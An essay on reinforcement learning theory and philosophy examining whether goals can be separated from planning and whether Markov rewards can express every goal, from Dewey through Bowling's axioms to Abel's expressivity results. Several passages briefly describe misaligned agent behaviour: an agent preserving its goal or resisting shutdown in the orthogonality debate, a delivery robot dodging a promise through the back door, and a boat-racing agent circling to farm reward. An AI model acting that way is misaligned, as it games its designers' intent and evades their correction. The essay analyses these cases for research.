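John Dewey, the American pragmatist, denied that people first fix an end and then look for means. He thought they act with *ends-in-view*, expected results that guide what they are doing now. They learn what a result is worth partly by learning what it takes to get it and what else comes with it, so judging the means is part of judging the end. Sudarminta (2014) attributes a strong version of this view to him, on which nobody can determine an end-in-view apart from the means actually available.

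Dewey's *Theory of Valuation* (1939) borrows an example from an essay by Charles Lamb. Villagers discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside, and they go on burning down houses to get more. They evidently like roast pork, but they can't judge from the pork alone whether they should want it when getting it means burning down a house.

A decision theorist can reply that the houses belong in the reward. If a meal is worth 10 and a house is worth 1,000, the planner will look for an oven or go without, even though the meal is still worth 10. This answers much of Dewey's case, because an MDP can assign values to means as easily as to ends. But it assumes that someone has already thought of the houses and knows what they are worth, and Dewey was asking how people arrive at such values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, he thought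 we make moral progress by revising our value judgements in response to the widest consequences of living by them. A designer who watches the robot flatten the tulips and then adds a penalty is doing something similar. The reward stays fixed while the planner runs, but the designer changes it between runs because of what the planner found.

The reply works less well for a person who takes up the piano to impress somebody and ends up playing for its own sake, because music was not among the original rewards. One can always say that the pianist wanted enjoyment all along and has found a better means to it, but an end as vague as "enjoyment" gives a planner very little guidance.

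### Ends that need filling in

Aristotle wrote that we deliberate about means and not about ends. Aurel Kolnai contradicted him in the title of a 1962 essay, *Deliberation Is of Ends*, and Henry Richardson developed a detailed alternative in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994). On this view, now known as *specificationism*, many of our ends are too vague to act on, and part of deliberation is making them more definite. For example, someone who wants a good holiday may decide to walk in the hills rather than lie on a beach. Taking the train is a means to that holiday, but choosing the hills is a decision about what a good holiday would be, and the person may need to know about trains, prices and weather to make it.

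Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, gives the example of Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist who had to choose between staying at Columbia and moving to Harvard. In the usual anecdote, a colleague tells him to apply his own theory, and Raiffa answers, "Come on, Ernest. This is serious." Petersen invents scores to show the difficulty. The totals below use two sets of weights he considers.

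| | Research | Comfort | Culture | Total with weights 5, 3, 2 | Total with weights 3, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 | 67 | 61 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 | 61 | 69 |

Any program can multiply the scores by the weights, but the answer depends on the weights, which can't be derived from the scores. In an interview, Raiffa said that he and his wife did the sums with ten objectives, then behaved for a week as if they had committed themselves, to see how they slept. This test makes sense only if the weights they wrote down might not have matched what they wanted.

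A follower of Hume would say that the Raiffas had one fixed end, a good life, and were investigating how to get it. Petersen doubts that this description differs sharply from the specificationist one. Which description is right makes little difference to someone writing a reward function, because either way they can assign the numbers only after a good deal of deliberation, which draws on facts about the options.

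### Petersen's argument about complex goals

Petersen (2016) had earlier applied the same idea to artificial agents. *Superintelligence as superethical* starts from the premise that any complex goal is too detailed for programmers to specify in advance. Even "maximise paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, or paperclips 20 nanometres long, or paperclips in a world with no paper left. An agent with such a goal would therefore have to learn what its goal is. But learning requires a standard of correctness. If the agent corrects its goal by some further standard, that standard was its real final goal; without one, the change is arbitrary and doesn't count as learning.

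Petersen calls this "Hume's dilemma" and tries to escape it by appealing to the overall coherence of the agent's beliefs and aims, a standard too formal to be a goal itself. A goal that both requires and forbids paperclips under 20 nanometres is incoherent, so the agent has to revise it. The agent can revise any belief or aim, and each can be a reason to revise another.

Bostrom has a reply that keeps the goal fixed. In a passage that Petersen quotes, he says that learning changes "only the AI's beliefs about the goal". His example is an agent whose final goal is to realise whatever values someone has described in an envelope. Suppose the delivery robot's envelope contains the garden penalty, which is either 0 or 3, and the robot assigns probability $q$ to 3. Because value is linear in the reward, the garden route is worth 9 − 3$q$ on average, against 7.29 for the corridor. The robot switches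 to the corridor when $q$ rises above 0.57, but its goal of obeying the envelope stays the same.

The reply works, but the designer must also write a rule telling the robot what counts as evidence about the envelope. If the envelope holds human values rather than one number, that rule may be as hard to write as the values were. Petersen makes the same complaint about Bostrom's preferred method of value learning. A short, fixed goal can therefore replace a complicated one only if the complexity moves to another part of the design.

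Petersen then argues that this sort of reasoning would make a superintelligent agent ethical. To be coherent over time, an agent must cooperate with its future selves. Software can copy and modify itself, so its future selves and its descendants are not sharply distinct. The agent should therefore expect its descendants to carry on its goals and, by the same logic, see itself as carrying on the goals of its human makers. As it reconciles their goals with everyone else's, it comes to reason impartially, which Petersen thinks is close to ethical reasoning.

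Petersen's argument looks weakest where it moves from an agent's goals back to its makers' intentions. People know that sexual pleasure evolved because it led to children, and they use contraception anyway. The comparison is imperfect because evolution had no intentions to respect, but it suggests that an agent can understand why it has its aims without adopting the purpose behind them. The philosopher Allan Gibbard, whom Petersen cites, raised a more general difficulty by imagining a perfectly coherent Caligula who seeks to maximise suffering. Petersen puts the chance that superintelligent agents would automatically be ethical at about 30%, and he concedes that the argument might not apply to an agent with a simple, precise goal. His premise about complex goals can be right even if his conclusion about ethics is wrong.

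### Two notions of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, criticize how others have used Bostrom's thesis. They reconstruct the standard case for existential risk with two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They argue that the first premise is plausible for *general* intelligence, which includes the ability to step back from a task and reconsider it, and the second for *instrumental* intelligence, which only finds ways to reach a given goal. If "intelligence" means different things in the two premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

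Müller and Cannon then try each meaning of "intelligence" in both premises. If both premises refer to general intelligence, orthogonality looks doubtful, because humans reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them. If both refer to instrumental intelligence, the danger seems to vanish. AlphaGo plays Go better than any human but threatens nobody, because it deals only with the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to leave this "frame" and consider, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can think this couldn't also think that some things are more important than winning at Go.

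Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that the program could have both thoughts, but would judge the second by its existing goal. Suppose an agent that wants paperclips wonders whether to protect ecosystems instead. It can compare the two goals only by the number of paperclips that would result, so it should nearly always keep the goal it has. Häggström allows for exceptions. The agent would change its goal if a more powerful AI promised it 10¹⁷ paperclips for doing so and threatened to destroy every paperclip otherwise. Dung draws the same distinction between being able to revise a goal and having a motive to do so.

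This seems a good reply for any agent that has a definite final goal. But Häggström also considers an agent that gives up paperclips for something worthier, and says that its goal can't have been to maximise paperclips. If every change of goal counts as evidence of a different underlying goal, then goals are stable by definition, and knowing that they are stable doesn't help a designer predict what an agent will do next year.

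Frames also cause a problem that Häggström's reply doesn't remove. In an MDP, the frame is the set of states and actions. Widening the frame doesn't by itself revise the final goal. In Müller and Cannon's example, a general who gives up a battle to win the war changes only a subgoal. However, a reward function assigns numbers only to the states and actions it was written for. A reward for winning positions on a Go board isn't defined for a win by bribery or for a dead opponent. Before the program can plan in the wider world, something has to extend the reward to cover it, and many extensions are equally consistent with the original reward. Müller and Cannon haven't shown that the program would choose an ethical one. But widening the frame does require someone, or the program itself, to specify the goal further, as Kolnai and Richardson would expect.

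### Agents that choose their goals

Researchers in *goal reasoning*, a branch of AI planning, build agents that set some of their own goals. *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* (2010), by Matthew Molineaux, Matthew Klenk and David Aha, describes a well-known design. The agent plans for its current goal and predicts what it should observe while carrying out the plan. When an observation doesn't match the prediction, the agent looks for an explanation, proposes a new goal in response, and decides which of its goals to pursue now.

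The delivery robot could work this way. Halfway along the corridor, it detects smoke where it expected clear air. It infers that there is a fire, forms the goal of raising the alarm, ranks that above delivering the parcel, and calls its planner for a new plan. The planner still takes a goal as its input, but another part of the robot now supplies it.

A designer could get the same behaviour from an ordinary MDP by adding fire to the states and a large reward for reporting it. Value iteration would then send the robot to the alarm without any change of goal. But the designer would have to list every emergency in advance and plan over all of them together, which quickly becomes unmanageable. Goal reasoning lets the agent consider a concern only when something goes wrong. However, the robot still needs rules that connect fires with alarms and rank alarms above parcels, and if the designer writes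 those rules, they specify much of what a reward function would have specified. The case against separation is stronger where the agent learns the rules or derives them from experience, since there may then be no list of aims that anyone wrote.

### Preferences as probabilities

*Active inference*, a theory of brains and artificial agents that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, removes the reward function and expresses preferences as beliefs. The agent has a probability distribution $p(o)$ over the observations $o$ it expects to make, and it gives high probability to the ones it prefers, as an animal might "expect" to be warm and fed. It chooses the policy with the lowest *expected free energy*:

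$$G(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\ln p(o)] \;-\; I_\pi$$

The first term is low when a policy leads to preferred observations. $I_\pi$ is the information about the state of the world that the agent expects to gain from those observations. Goal-seeking and curiosity are therefore terms in the same sum, measured in the same units.

In the delivery example, this makes it possible to prefer that the robot choose its route by a fair coin toss, which no reward could express on its own. Let the observation be the route taken, and let $p$ give each route a probability of one half. Then the first term is ln 2, or about 0.69, whatever the robot does. A robot that always takes the garden learns nothing from seeing its route, so its expected free energy is 0.69. With the coin toss, the route is uncertain beforehand, and seeing it yields 0.69 units of information. This lowers the total to 0, which is a better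 score. In practice, most programs of this kind score only fixed sequences of actions, so they never score the coin toss itself. They then choose a sequence at random, favoring those with better scores. If the two routes score equally, the robot is still equally likely to take either one.

Goals remain partly separate from planning despite the change of vocabulary. Someone still has to supply $p(o)$, and Petersen remarks that Friston's approach takes the specification of goals for granted. A designer who starts with a reward $r(o)$ can convert it by making $p(o)$ proportional to $e^{r(o)}$, so that an observation with a reward 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

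However, doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged in an MDP but can change what an active-inference agent does. Suppose an active-inference robot can take a direct route, which scores 1 unit better on preferences, or one past a noticeboard, which offers 1.5 units more information. It goes past the noticeboard. If the designer doubles the rewards before converting them to preferences, the direct route's advantage grows to 2 units, and the robot takes that route instead. An MDP planner would visit the noticeboard only if the notice might help it get more reward later. The designer of an active-inference robot therefore has to decide how much each preference matters compared with gaining information, which requires knowing how the planner values information.

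## Can every goal be written as a reward?

No reward on the delivery robot's states can make a fair coin toss between the garden and the corridor better than both fixed routes. This is one exception to sufficiency, and the number of others depends on what counts as a goal. The usual form of the sufficiency claim is the *reward hypothesis*. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed in 2004 that maximising expected total reward covers "all of what we mean by goals and purposes".

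*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) explains why the hypothesis matters so much. John McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If his definition and Sutton's reward hypothesis are both right, solving reinforcement learning is enough to build AI.

To test the hypothesis, Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a set of preferences over *histories* (sequences of observations and actions) and over lotteries that assign probabilities to histories. The preferences don't depend on the environment, which only determines which lotteries the agent can bring about. A reward expresses the goal if ranking policies by reward gives the same order as ranking them by these preferences.

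### The expected-utility axioms

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave four conditions in the 1940s under which someone's preferences over lotteries amount to maximising an average.

*Completeness* requires an agent to judge, for every pair of lotteries, either that one is better or that they are equally good. This rules out having no view, which is different from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between an apple and a banana will take the banana if a penny comes with it, but someone who can't compare justice with mercy may still be unable to choose after a small improvement to one of them.

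*Transitivity* requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. It rules out circular preferences.

*Independence* requires that if A is better than B, a coin toss between A and C is better than the same toss between B and C. It rules out limits on averages. Suppose the robot should deliver as fast as possible but may cross the garden on at most half of its trips. "Always the corridor" is then better than "always the garden", which breaks the limit. If each is mixed half and half with "always the corridor", the preference reverses, because the first mixture still uses the corridor every time, while the second crosses the garden on half the trips, which is allowed and faster. Bowling and colleagues find the same reversal in *constrained MDPs*, where an agent maximises one reward subject to limits on the expected totals of others.

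*Continuity* requires that if A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. This rules out absolute priorities, such as a designer might have if no gain in speed could justify any risk of losing the parcel. A penalty of a million for losing it only approximates this priority. The garden route is worth 1.71 more than the corridor, so the robot would take it even at a risk of up to about 1.7 in a million. For a particular building, the designer could find the smallest risk the robot can take and set the penalty high enough to deter it, but no finite penalty is high enough for every building.

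Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when some *utility function* $u$ assigns each history a number such that preferred lotteries have higher average utility.

### The condition on time

A utility function scores whole histories, whereas an MDP needs a reward for each step. One simple conversion rewards each step by the change in utility it causes. The rewards then add up to the utility of the whole history, so the four axioms already make a version of the reward hypothesis true. But the reward for a step may now depend on everything that came before it. Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom to get a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

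Take two histories, $A$ and $B$, and put the same step $t$ in front of each. *Temporal γ-indifference* requires that this shrinks the difference between them by a factor that depends only on $t$:

$$u(tA) - u(tB) = \gamma(t)\,\big[u(A) - u(B)\big]$$

Bowling and colleagues write the axiom as indifference between two lotteries, so that it restricts preferences directly. The factor $\gamma(t)$ lies between 0 and 1. If $\gamma(t) = 1$, someone with an even chance of two histories doesn't mind which of them the extra step delays, even if one is far better.

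Now let $B$ be the empty history, with utility 0, and write $r(t)$ for the utility of the step on its own. The equation becomes

$$u(tA) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(A)$$

which is the formula for a discounted return, one step at a time. Conversely, any Markov reward with such a discount satisfies all five axioms. So the reward hypothesis holds for exactly those preferences that satisfy them, provided the discount may vary from step to step. A single fixed γ, as in an ordinary MDP, is a stricter requirement.

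Because $\gamma(t)$ is never negative, an earlier step can weaken a preference between two continuations but can't reverse it. The fifth axiom therefore rules out any goal that makes the right action in a given state depend on what happened earlier. An example is the goal that a robot take the corridor if it has promised to and the garden if it hasn't.

Whether a goal satisfies the axiom also depends on whose observations make up the histories. Bowling and colleagues call a goal *subjective* if it belongs to the agent, which must then compute the reward from its own latest observation and action. A goal is *objective* if it belongs to a designer, who may observe more. For example, the robot may have left by the time the customer opens the parcel and finds a broken vase, but the designer hears about it and can send the robot a lower reward. The designer's records can also include facts about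 the past, such as which promises are outstanding. A goal that breaks the axiom when the histories contain only the robot's observations can therefore satisfy it when they contain the designer's.

### Tasks that no reward expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, start from a known environment instead. A designer, Alice, has a task in mind and must convey it through a Markov reward to an agent, Bob. The task can take three forms:

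- A *set of acceptable policies*. The reward must make all of them optimal and every other policy worse. In a looser version, the acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each beats every unacceptable one.
- An *ordering of policies*, which might separate excellent policies from good ones and good ones from bad.
- An *ordering of trajectories*, such as a preference for reaching the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, a halfway point within twenty.

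For each form, Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks have no Markov reward. Their main example has two states and two actions, $a$ and $b$, and Alice wants Bob to choose each action in exactly one state. Suppose for simplicity that Bob alternates between the states whatever he does. Every policy then has the same discounted number of visits to each state, $w_1$ and $w_2$. Write $V_{ab}$ for the value of taking $a$ in state 1 and $b$ in state 2:

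$$V_{ab} = w_1 R(1,a) + w_2 R(2,b) \qquad V_{ba} = w_1 R(1,b) + w_2 R(2,a)$$

Alice wants these two policies. Their values add up to the same four terms as the values of the two she doesn't want:

$$V_{ab} + V_{ba} = V_{aa} + V_{bb}$$

If both wanted policies are optimal, each has the highest possible value, $V^*$, so the left side is $2V^*$. Neither unwanted policy can exceed $V^*$, so both must equal $V^*$, and Bob has no reason to avoid them. The looser version fails too, because two numbers can't both be larger than two others with the same sum.

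The reason is that the Bellman equation determines which actions are optimal separately for each state. If $a$ and $b$ are both optimal in every state, then every policy that picks either one in each state is also optimal. A reward can mark which actions are acceptable in each state, but it can't make the right action in one state depend on the choice made in another.

For this reason, "always move in the same direction" cannot be expressed as a reward on a grid where the state is only the agent's position. Four policies satisfy the instruction, one for each direction. For all four to be optimal from every starting cell, every direction must be optimal in every cell, which makes policies that mix directions optimal too. On a three-by-three grid, a reward that makes the four wanted policies optimal makes all 262,144 deterministic policies optimal.

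Bowling and colleagues attribute the two-state failure to a violation of their fifth axiom. Alice prefers $b$ in the second state if she took $a$ in the first, and $a$ if she took $b$, so her first action reverses her preference.

Abel and colleagues give another kind of counterexample, in which Alice cares what Bob would do in a state he never reaches. Two policies that differ only in that state have the same value under any reward. This seems less damaging to the hypothesis, because by Bowling and colleagues' definition, policies that lead to the same histories serve a goal equally well. A designer who does care about the unreached state can also give the agent a small chance of starting in it.

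### A test for expressibility

Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm for deciding whether a suitable reward exists. It computes the occupancy measure of each acceptable policy. A policy's value is its visits multiplied by the rewards, so the requirement that one policy beat another is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. The algorithm then uses linear programming, a standard method for optimising under such inequalities, to search for rewards that put the acceptable policies ahead by the largest margin ε. If this largest ε is positive, the rewards found express the task; otherwise, no suitable reward exists.

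The algorithm compares the acceptable policies only with the *fringe*, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. This is enough because an agent can get from any suboptimal policy to an optimal one by changing one state's action at a time, improving the policy with each change. If the optimal policies are acceptable, the path from any unacceptable policy passes through the fringe, so a reward that puts the fringe below the acceptable policies puts all other unacceptable policies below them too. In the two-state example, the fringe constraints include $V_{ab} \ge V_{aa} + \epsilon$ and $V_{ba} \ge V_{bb} + \epsilon$. Adding them gives $0 \ge 2\epsilon$, so no reward satisfies the program's constraints.

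Abel and colleagues tested how common such failures are by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, in environments that usually had four states and three actions. They varied six features in turn, including the number of states, the discount factor and the randomness of the transitions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets could not be expressed by any reward. The looser version of the task was expressible more often than the strict one. Sets were also expressible less often when their policies were less alike, as the two-state example suggests.

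The experiment shows that inexpressible tasks aren't confined to contrived examples, but real designers don't choose acceptable policies at random, so it can't show how often they will meet one. It also assumes that Alice knows the transition probabilities and can list the policies she would accept. A designer who could do that for a realistic problem would hardly need a planner. (Even then, a task with a suitable reward in each of several environments may have no single reward for all of them.)

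The result also depends on defining a task as a *set* of policies. If Alice wants one particular deterministic policy, she can always get it by assigning a reward of 1 to the prescribed action in each state and 0 to every other action. Reward is then trivially sufficient, but only because Alice has done the planning herself.

### Several aims, risk and possibility

Skalse and Abate, in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2023), require a reward to rank all policies correctly. They argue that an agent rarely finds the optimal policy in a complex problem, so the reward must correctly rank the policies it might find instead. They show that, by this standard, Markov rewards can't express most tasks in three broad classes.

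*Multi-objective* tasks have several rewards and a rule for combining them. Suppose the garden's owner loses 1 if the robot crosses the garden, and the corridor's tenants lose 1 if it uses the corridor. A designer who wants to protect whichever party does worse will again choose the fair coin toss. Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward can express only weighted sums, and no weighted sum of the two losses makes the coin toss better than both fixed routes. Their theorem also implies that a single reward cannot express a rule that puts one aim strictly before another, except in degenerate cases.

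The most familiar *risk-sensitive* tasks replace the return with a concave function of it, so that each extra unit counts for less. Suppose an agent maximises the average square root of its total undiscounted earnings and must choose between a certain 5 and an even chance of 11 or nothing. If it has earned nothing so far, the certain 5 is worth √5 = 2.24 and the gamble ½√11 = 1.66, so it should take the 5. If it has already earned 100, the certain 5 is worth √105 = 10.247 and the gamble ½(√111 + √100) = 10.268, so it should gamble. The right choice in the same state depends on past earnings, which a Markov reward can't depend on. These preferences satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and violate only the condition on time.

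Skalse and Abate prove a general version. If γ is at least 0.5 and two rewards rank every possible trajectory in the same order, their returns can differ only by a scale factor and a constant. This rules out square roots, logarithms and the other usual models of risk aversion. The result doesn't apply to environments where only one path leads to each state, since the state then records the past. A designer could exploit this exception, but the reward would then depend on how the environment's states are connected.

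*Modal* tasks concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. Skalse and Abate's example is the instruction that the agent should always be able to return to where it started. If a door in the delivery robot's building locks behind it, the designer can penalise going through, but that penalty would be a mistake in a building where the same door stays unlocked. Skalse and Abate prove that every modal task has an equivalent ordinary reward in any one environment, but that no single reward works in all environments unless the task never depended on what was possible. Modal tasks are therefore evidence against independence more than against sufficiency.

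### Remembering a promise

The standard way to handle goals that depend on the past is to add the relevant part of the past to the state. Suppose that on some mornings the gardener asks the delivery robot to stay out of the garden that day, and the robot agrees. Crossing the garden should carry a penalty of 3 if the robot has promised not to, and no penalty otherwise. The original reward table has only one entry for entering the garden, so it gives the same penalty whether or not the robot has promised.

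If the state also records whether there is a promise, the six original states become twelve, and the table can subtract 3 only in "depot, promised". Value iteration then gives a policy that takes the robot along the corridor on days with a promise and through the garden on other days.

A *reward machine*, which Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, does this systematically. It has a finite set of memory states, a rule for moving between them in response to what happens, and a reward function for each move. Here the memory states are "no promise" and "promise", and the gardener's request moves the machine from one to the other. The planner treats each pair of an ordinary state and a memory state as a single state, so any MDP planner can be used.

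The number of states grows quickly with the number of things to remember. With ten separate promises, each outstanding or not, six states become 6,144, and with twenty they become about 6.3 million. If each of the ten promises also has a deadline up to thirty steps away, the memory must include the time left on each, which makes nearly 5 quadrillion states. Abel and colleagues give this growth as a reason to study Markov rewards, since a reward that may depend on the whole history is hard to learn.

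The designer must also decide what counts as a promise, when it lapses, and whether the gardener can release the robot from it. The rule that updates the robot's memory encodes these decisions, so the reward alone no longer specifies the whole goal.

The repaired reward may still not be what the designer meant. Suppose the gardener waits at the depot's front door every morning, and the robot can avoid the request by taking one extra step to leave by the back. The garden route then delivers on the third step and is worth 8.1, more than the 7.29 the robot would get by making the promise and keeping it. The penalty for breaking promises therefore gives the robot a reason to avoid making them, and the planner sends it out of the back door.

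### Changing what the planner maximises

A designer can also keep the states and replace the expected total reward with another objective. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare 17 ways of stating an objective. For every pair, they ask whether one can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. Ordinary Markov rewards are far from the most expressive, but Subramani and colleagues argue that none of the 17 is both expressive enough to cover the others and easy to optimise with current techniques.

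Reward machines, for instance, can't express some tasks that *linear temporal logic* can. In this language the designer writes a formula such as "always avoid the garden until the gate is open", and the agent maximises the probability that it comes true. But a formula is either true or false, so in a deterministic environment it can't rank three deterministic policies as best, middling and worst, as ordinary rewards can. The *long-run average* of rewards isn't affected by anything that happens only at the start. *Regularised* objectives add a term that depends on the policy's action probabilities. With a bonus for randomness and a garden penalty of exactly 1.71, tossing a fair coin becomes the robot's best policy.

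Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, develop planners for objectives that depend on the whole probability distribution of the return, such as the average of its worst outcomes. Ordinary value iteration keeps only the mean for each state, while theirs keeps the distribution. They also add a number called *stock* to the state. After each reward $r$, the stock $c$ changes to

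$$c' = \frac{c + r}{\gamma}$$

Without discounting, the stock is the agent's starting stock plus its earnings so far. Dividing by the discount factor γ keeps past earnings on the same scale as future ones. The agent that had to choose between a certain 5 and a gamble could take the 5 when its stock is 0 and the gamble when its stock is 100.

Ávila Pires and colleagues show how to turn some of these objectives back into ordinary rewards on the enlarged states. But they prove that, even with stock, classic dynamic programming can't optimise every objective that the distributional version can. Redesigning the reward has limits because a reward on enlarged states still ranks policies by an expected total, so it can't reproduce a ranking that breaks independence or continuity, however much the agent remembers. For some objectives the designer therefore has to change the planner as well, which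 weakens the practical case for treating goals as a separate input.

### Should the hypothesis be given up?

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) call the reward hypothesis the third dogma, though they concede that the word hardly fits, since Sutton offered it as a hypothesis and it led to many of the field's best results. They object that anyone who writes down a Markov reward commits the goal to all five axioms, usually without asking whether the goal should satisfy them, but they don't ask researchers to abandon the hypothesis.

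Their main objection is to completeness, the assumption that any two outcomes can be compared. A walk on the beach and a good breakfast may have no common measure, and the philosopher Ruth Chang observes that a stick can't be greater than a billiard ball except in some respect, such as length or mass. A defender can answer that the robot must do something at the depot, so the designer may as well supply the numbers. The numbers would let the robot choose, but that doesn't show that they describe what the designer valued.

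They also say that independence excludes risk-sensitive goals, but it excludes only some of them. The square-root agent is averse to risk and satisfies independence. Choices like those in Maurice Allais's paradox violate it. Many people prefer a guaranteed million to a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing, but also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. The second pair of options is the first with an 89% chance of a million removed from each, so independence requires anyone who prefers the guaranteed million to prefer the 11% chance of one million as well.

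Defenders can reply that such choices are mistakes. Bowling and colleagues point out that people's behaviour can differ from the goals they would express, so evidence of irrational behaviour doesn't refute the hypothesis. They also suggest a test of coherence: what an agent should do after some history should not depend on histories that didn't happen. The limit on garden crossings fails this test. If the garden gate is locked on half of all mornings, the robot may cross whenever the gate is open, but if the gate is never locked, the robot may cross only every other time. Whether it may cross on a morning when the gate is open therefore depends on what happens on other mornings. This looks odd if each trip is judged alone, but it would make sense to a manager who has agreed a quota with the garden's owner. The test rules out goals about averages by assumption.

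In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton made the bolder claim that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. This claim concerns where abilities come from. Learning to deliver parcels in a rich enough world might produce perception, language and planning, even if no reward could express a preference for tossing a coin. The results on inexpressible tasks therefore do little to undermine the claim. The claim also does little to support sufficiency, since a highly intelligent robot would still break its promise to the gardener if keeping promises didn't affect its reward. Peter Vamplew and colleagues disputed the claim itself in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022), arguing, partly from biology, that important aspects of intelligence require several separate rewards.

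## Can a reward be written without knowing the environment?

If the delivery robot's corridor route delivers on the eleventh step, it returns only 10 × 0.9¹⁰ = 3.49. With a garden penalty of 3, the garden route still returns 6, so the robot crosses the garden. Any penalty above 5.51 would keep it out, and the earlier penalty of 10 still works for a corridor of any length. Independence fails only if some wish has no single reward that satisfies it in every environment.

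### One task in several environments

Abel and colleagues prove that such wishes exist. Their example has two buildings, each with two rooms and two buttons. The agent starts in either room with equal probability. In the first building, button 1 keeps the agent where it is and button 2 sends it to the other room. In the second building, the buttons are swapped. Alice wants the agent to press button 1 in room 1 and button 2 in room 2.

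In the first building, those presses bring the agent to room 1 and keep it there, so Alice can set a reward of 1 for room 1 and −1 for room 2. In the second building, the same presses bring the agent to room 2 and keep it there, so she has to swap the two numbers. No single reward works for both buildings, because room 1 would have to be both better and worse than room 2.

The proof covers only rewards that depend on the state. If Alice can reward actions too, she can give a reward of 1 for each correct press, which works in both buildings. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar cases exist for rewards on actions, and one is not hard to find.

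Suppose a robot receives one order at each step, from customer A or customer B, and can fill it or ignore it. The manager wants every order filled, but thinks always ignoring A is as bad as always ignoring B, however often each orders. Let $x$ be the extra reward for filling one of A's orders instead of ignoring it, and $y$ the same for B. With γ = 0.9, the discounted number of orders is 10. In a town where half the orders come from each customer, always ignoring A loses 5$x$ in reward and always ignoring B loses 5$y$, so $x$ must equal $y$. In a town where A places one order in five, the losses are 2$x$ and 8$y$, so $x$ must be four times $y$. Both conditions hold only if $x$ and $y$ are zero, in which case the robot has no reason to fill any orders. The manager could add the order rates to the state and let the reward depend on them, but that amounts to writing a separate reward for each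 town.

Abel and colleagues conclude that Alice must know "precisely which environment Bob will inhabit". This goes further than their theorem, which shows only that some tasks require such knowledge. They also give an algorithm for cases where Alice knows only a list of possible environments, all with the same states and actions. The algorithm combines the inequalities for all of them in one linear program, then returns a reward that works in every environment on the list or reports that none exists.

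### Instructions that carry over

In *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (2017), Littman, Topcu and colleagues compare a reward function to a computer program that takes an environment as input and outputs a policy. Ideally, the same program would work on every input, but they give a small example in which it doesn't.

A robot has two routes to a goal. On the first, it always bumps into something once before reaching the goal. On the second, it slips with probability $p$ and stays stuck against a wall forever, and otherwise it reaches the goal without a bump. The designer wants to maximize the probability of reaching the goal without any bumps. That probability is 0 on the first route and $1 - p$ on the second, so the robot should take the second whenever $p$ is below 1.

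Now let the reward be 1 for reaching the goal and −$r$ for every step spent against an obstacle, with γ = 0.8. The second route has the higher return if

$$r\left(1 - \frac{p}{1-\gamma}\right) > \gamma p$$

If the chance of slipping is $p$ = 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 works. If $p$ = 0.3, the bracket is −0.5, so no penalty works. Staying stuck forever incurs 1/(1 − γ) = 5 times the penalty of a single bump. Once $p$ reaches 0.2, the second route has at least as many discounted bumps on average as the first, and a larger penalty cannot help. This happens because the reward depends on the number of bumps, while the designer cares about whether any bump occurs.

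A designer who knew the building could penalise the bump on the first route but not the trap on the second. The robot would then choose correctly for any $p$ below 1. But the designer would have to know which obstacle is the trap, and the worse accident would carry no penalty.

Littman and colleagues propose writing the task in a form of linear temporal logic instead. Given the formula "avoid bumps until you reach the goal", the agent picks the second route at every slip probability. But tasks written in ordinary temporal logic are hard to learn from experience. If the formula is "stay in the good state forever", an action that never fails satisfies it with probability 1, while one that fails once in a million steps satisfies it with probability 0. No fixed number of trials can always tell the two apart. In *geometric* linear temporal logic (GLTL), each requirement has a constant chance of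 expiring at every step. With an expiry chance of 0.1, an action that fails once in a thousand steps satisfies the requirement with probability about 0.99, so small errors in the estimated probabilities have little effect. The planner adds a small memory to the state, much as a reward machine does, and can then penalise the first bump without penalising later ones.

The expiry chance makes the reward depend partly on the environment again. If the chance is 0.1 per step, a two-step route with a 30% risk of a bump succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.9² = 0.57. A safe route of eleven steps succeeds with probability 0.9¹¹ = 0.31, so the robot takes the risky route. To make it prefer the safe one, the designer has to lower the expiry chance below about 3.9%, a threshold that depends on the lengths of the routes.

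Later work tests whether formulas still work in practice when the layout changes. *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) gives agents instructions such as "avoid green until you reach blue" in randomly generated layouts, and leaves out one established test environment because its layout never changes. A formula like this can apply to a new layout because it doesn't specify distances or routes, but the agent still needs some way to recognise green and blue in each one.

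### When the reward includes the means

In chess, a designer can write the reward without knowing any strategy: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position. As Van Roy (2025) notes in *Reward Learning*, a player cares about protecting the queen only because it helps to win. Few tasks have such a clear goal. Designers often reward steps that usually lead to the result they want, partly because frequent rewards make learning faster. In a 2016 case, designers rewarded a boat-racing agent for hitting targets along the course. It learned to drive in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly without finishing the lap.

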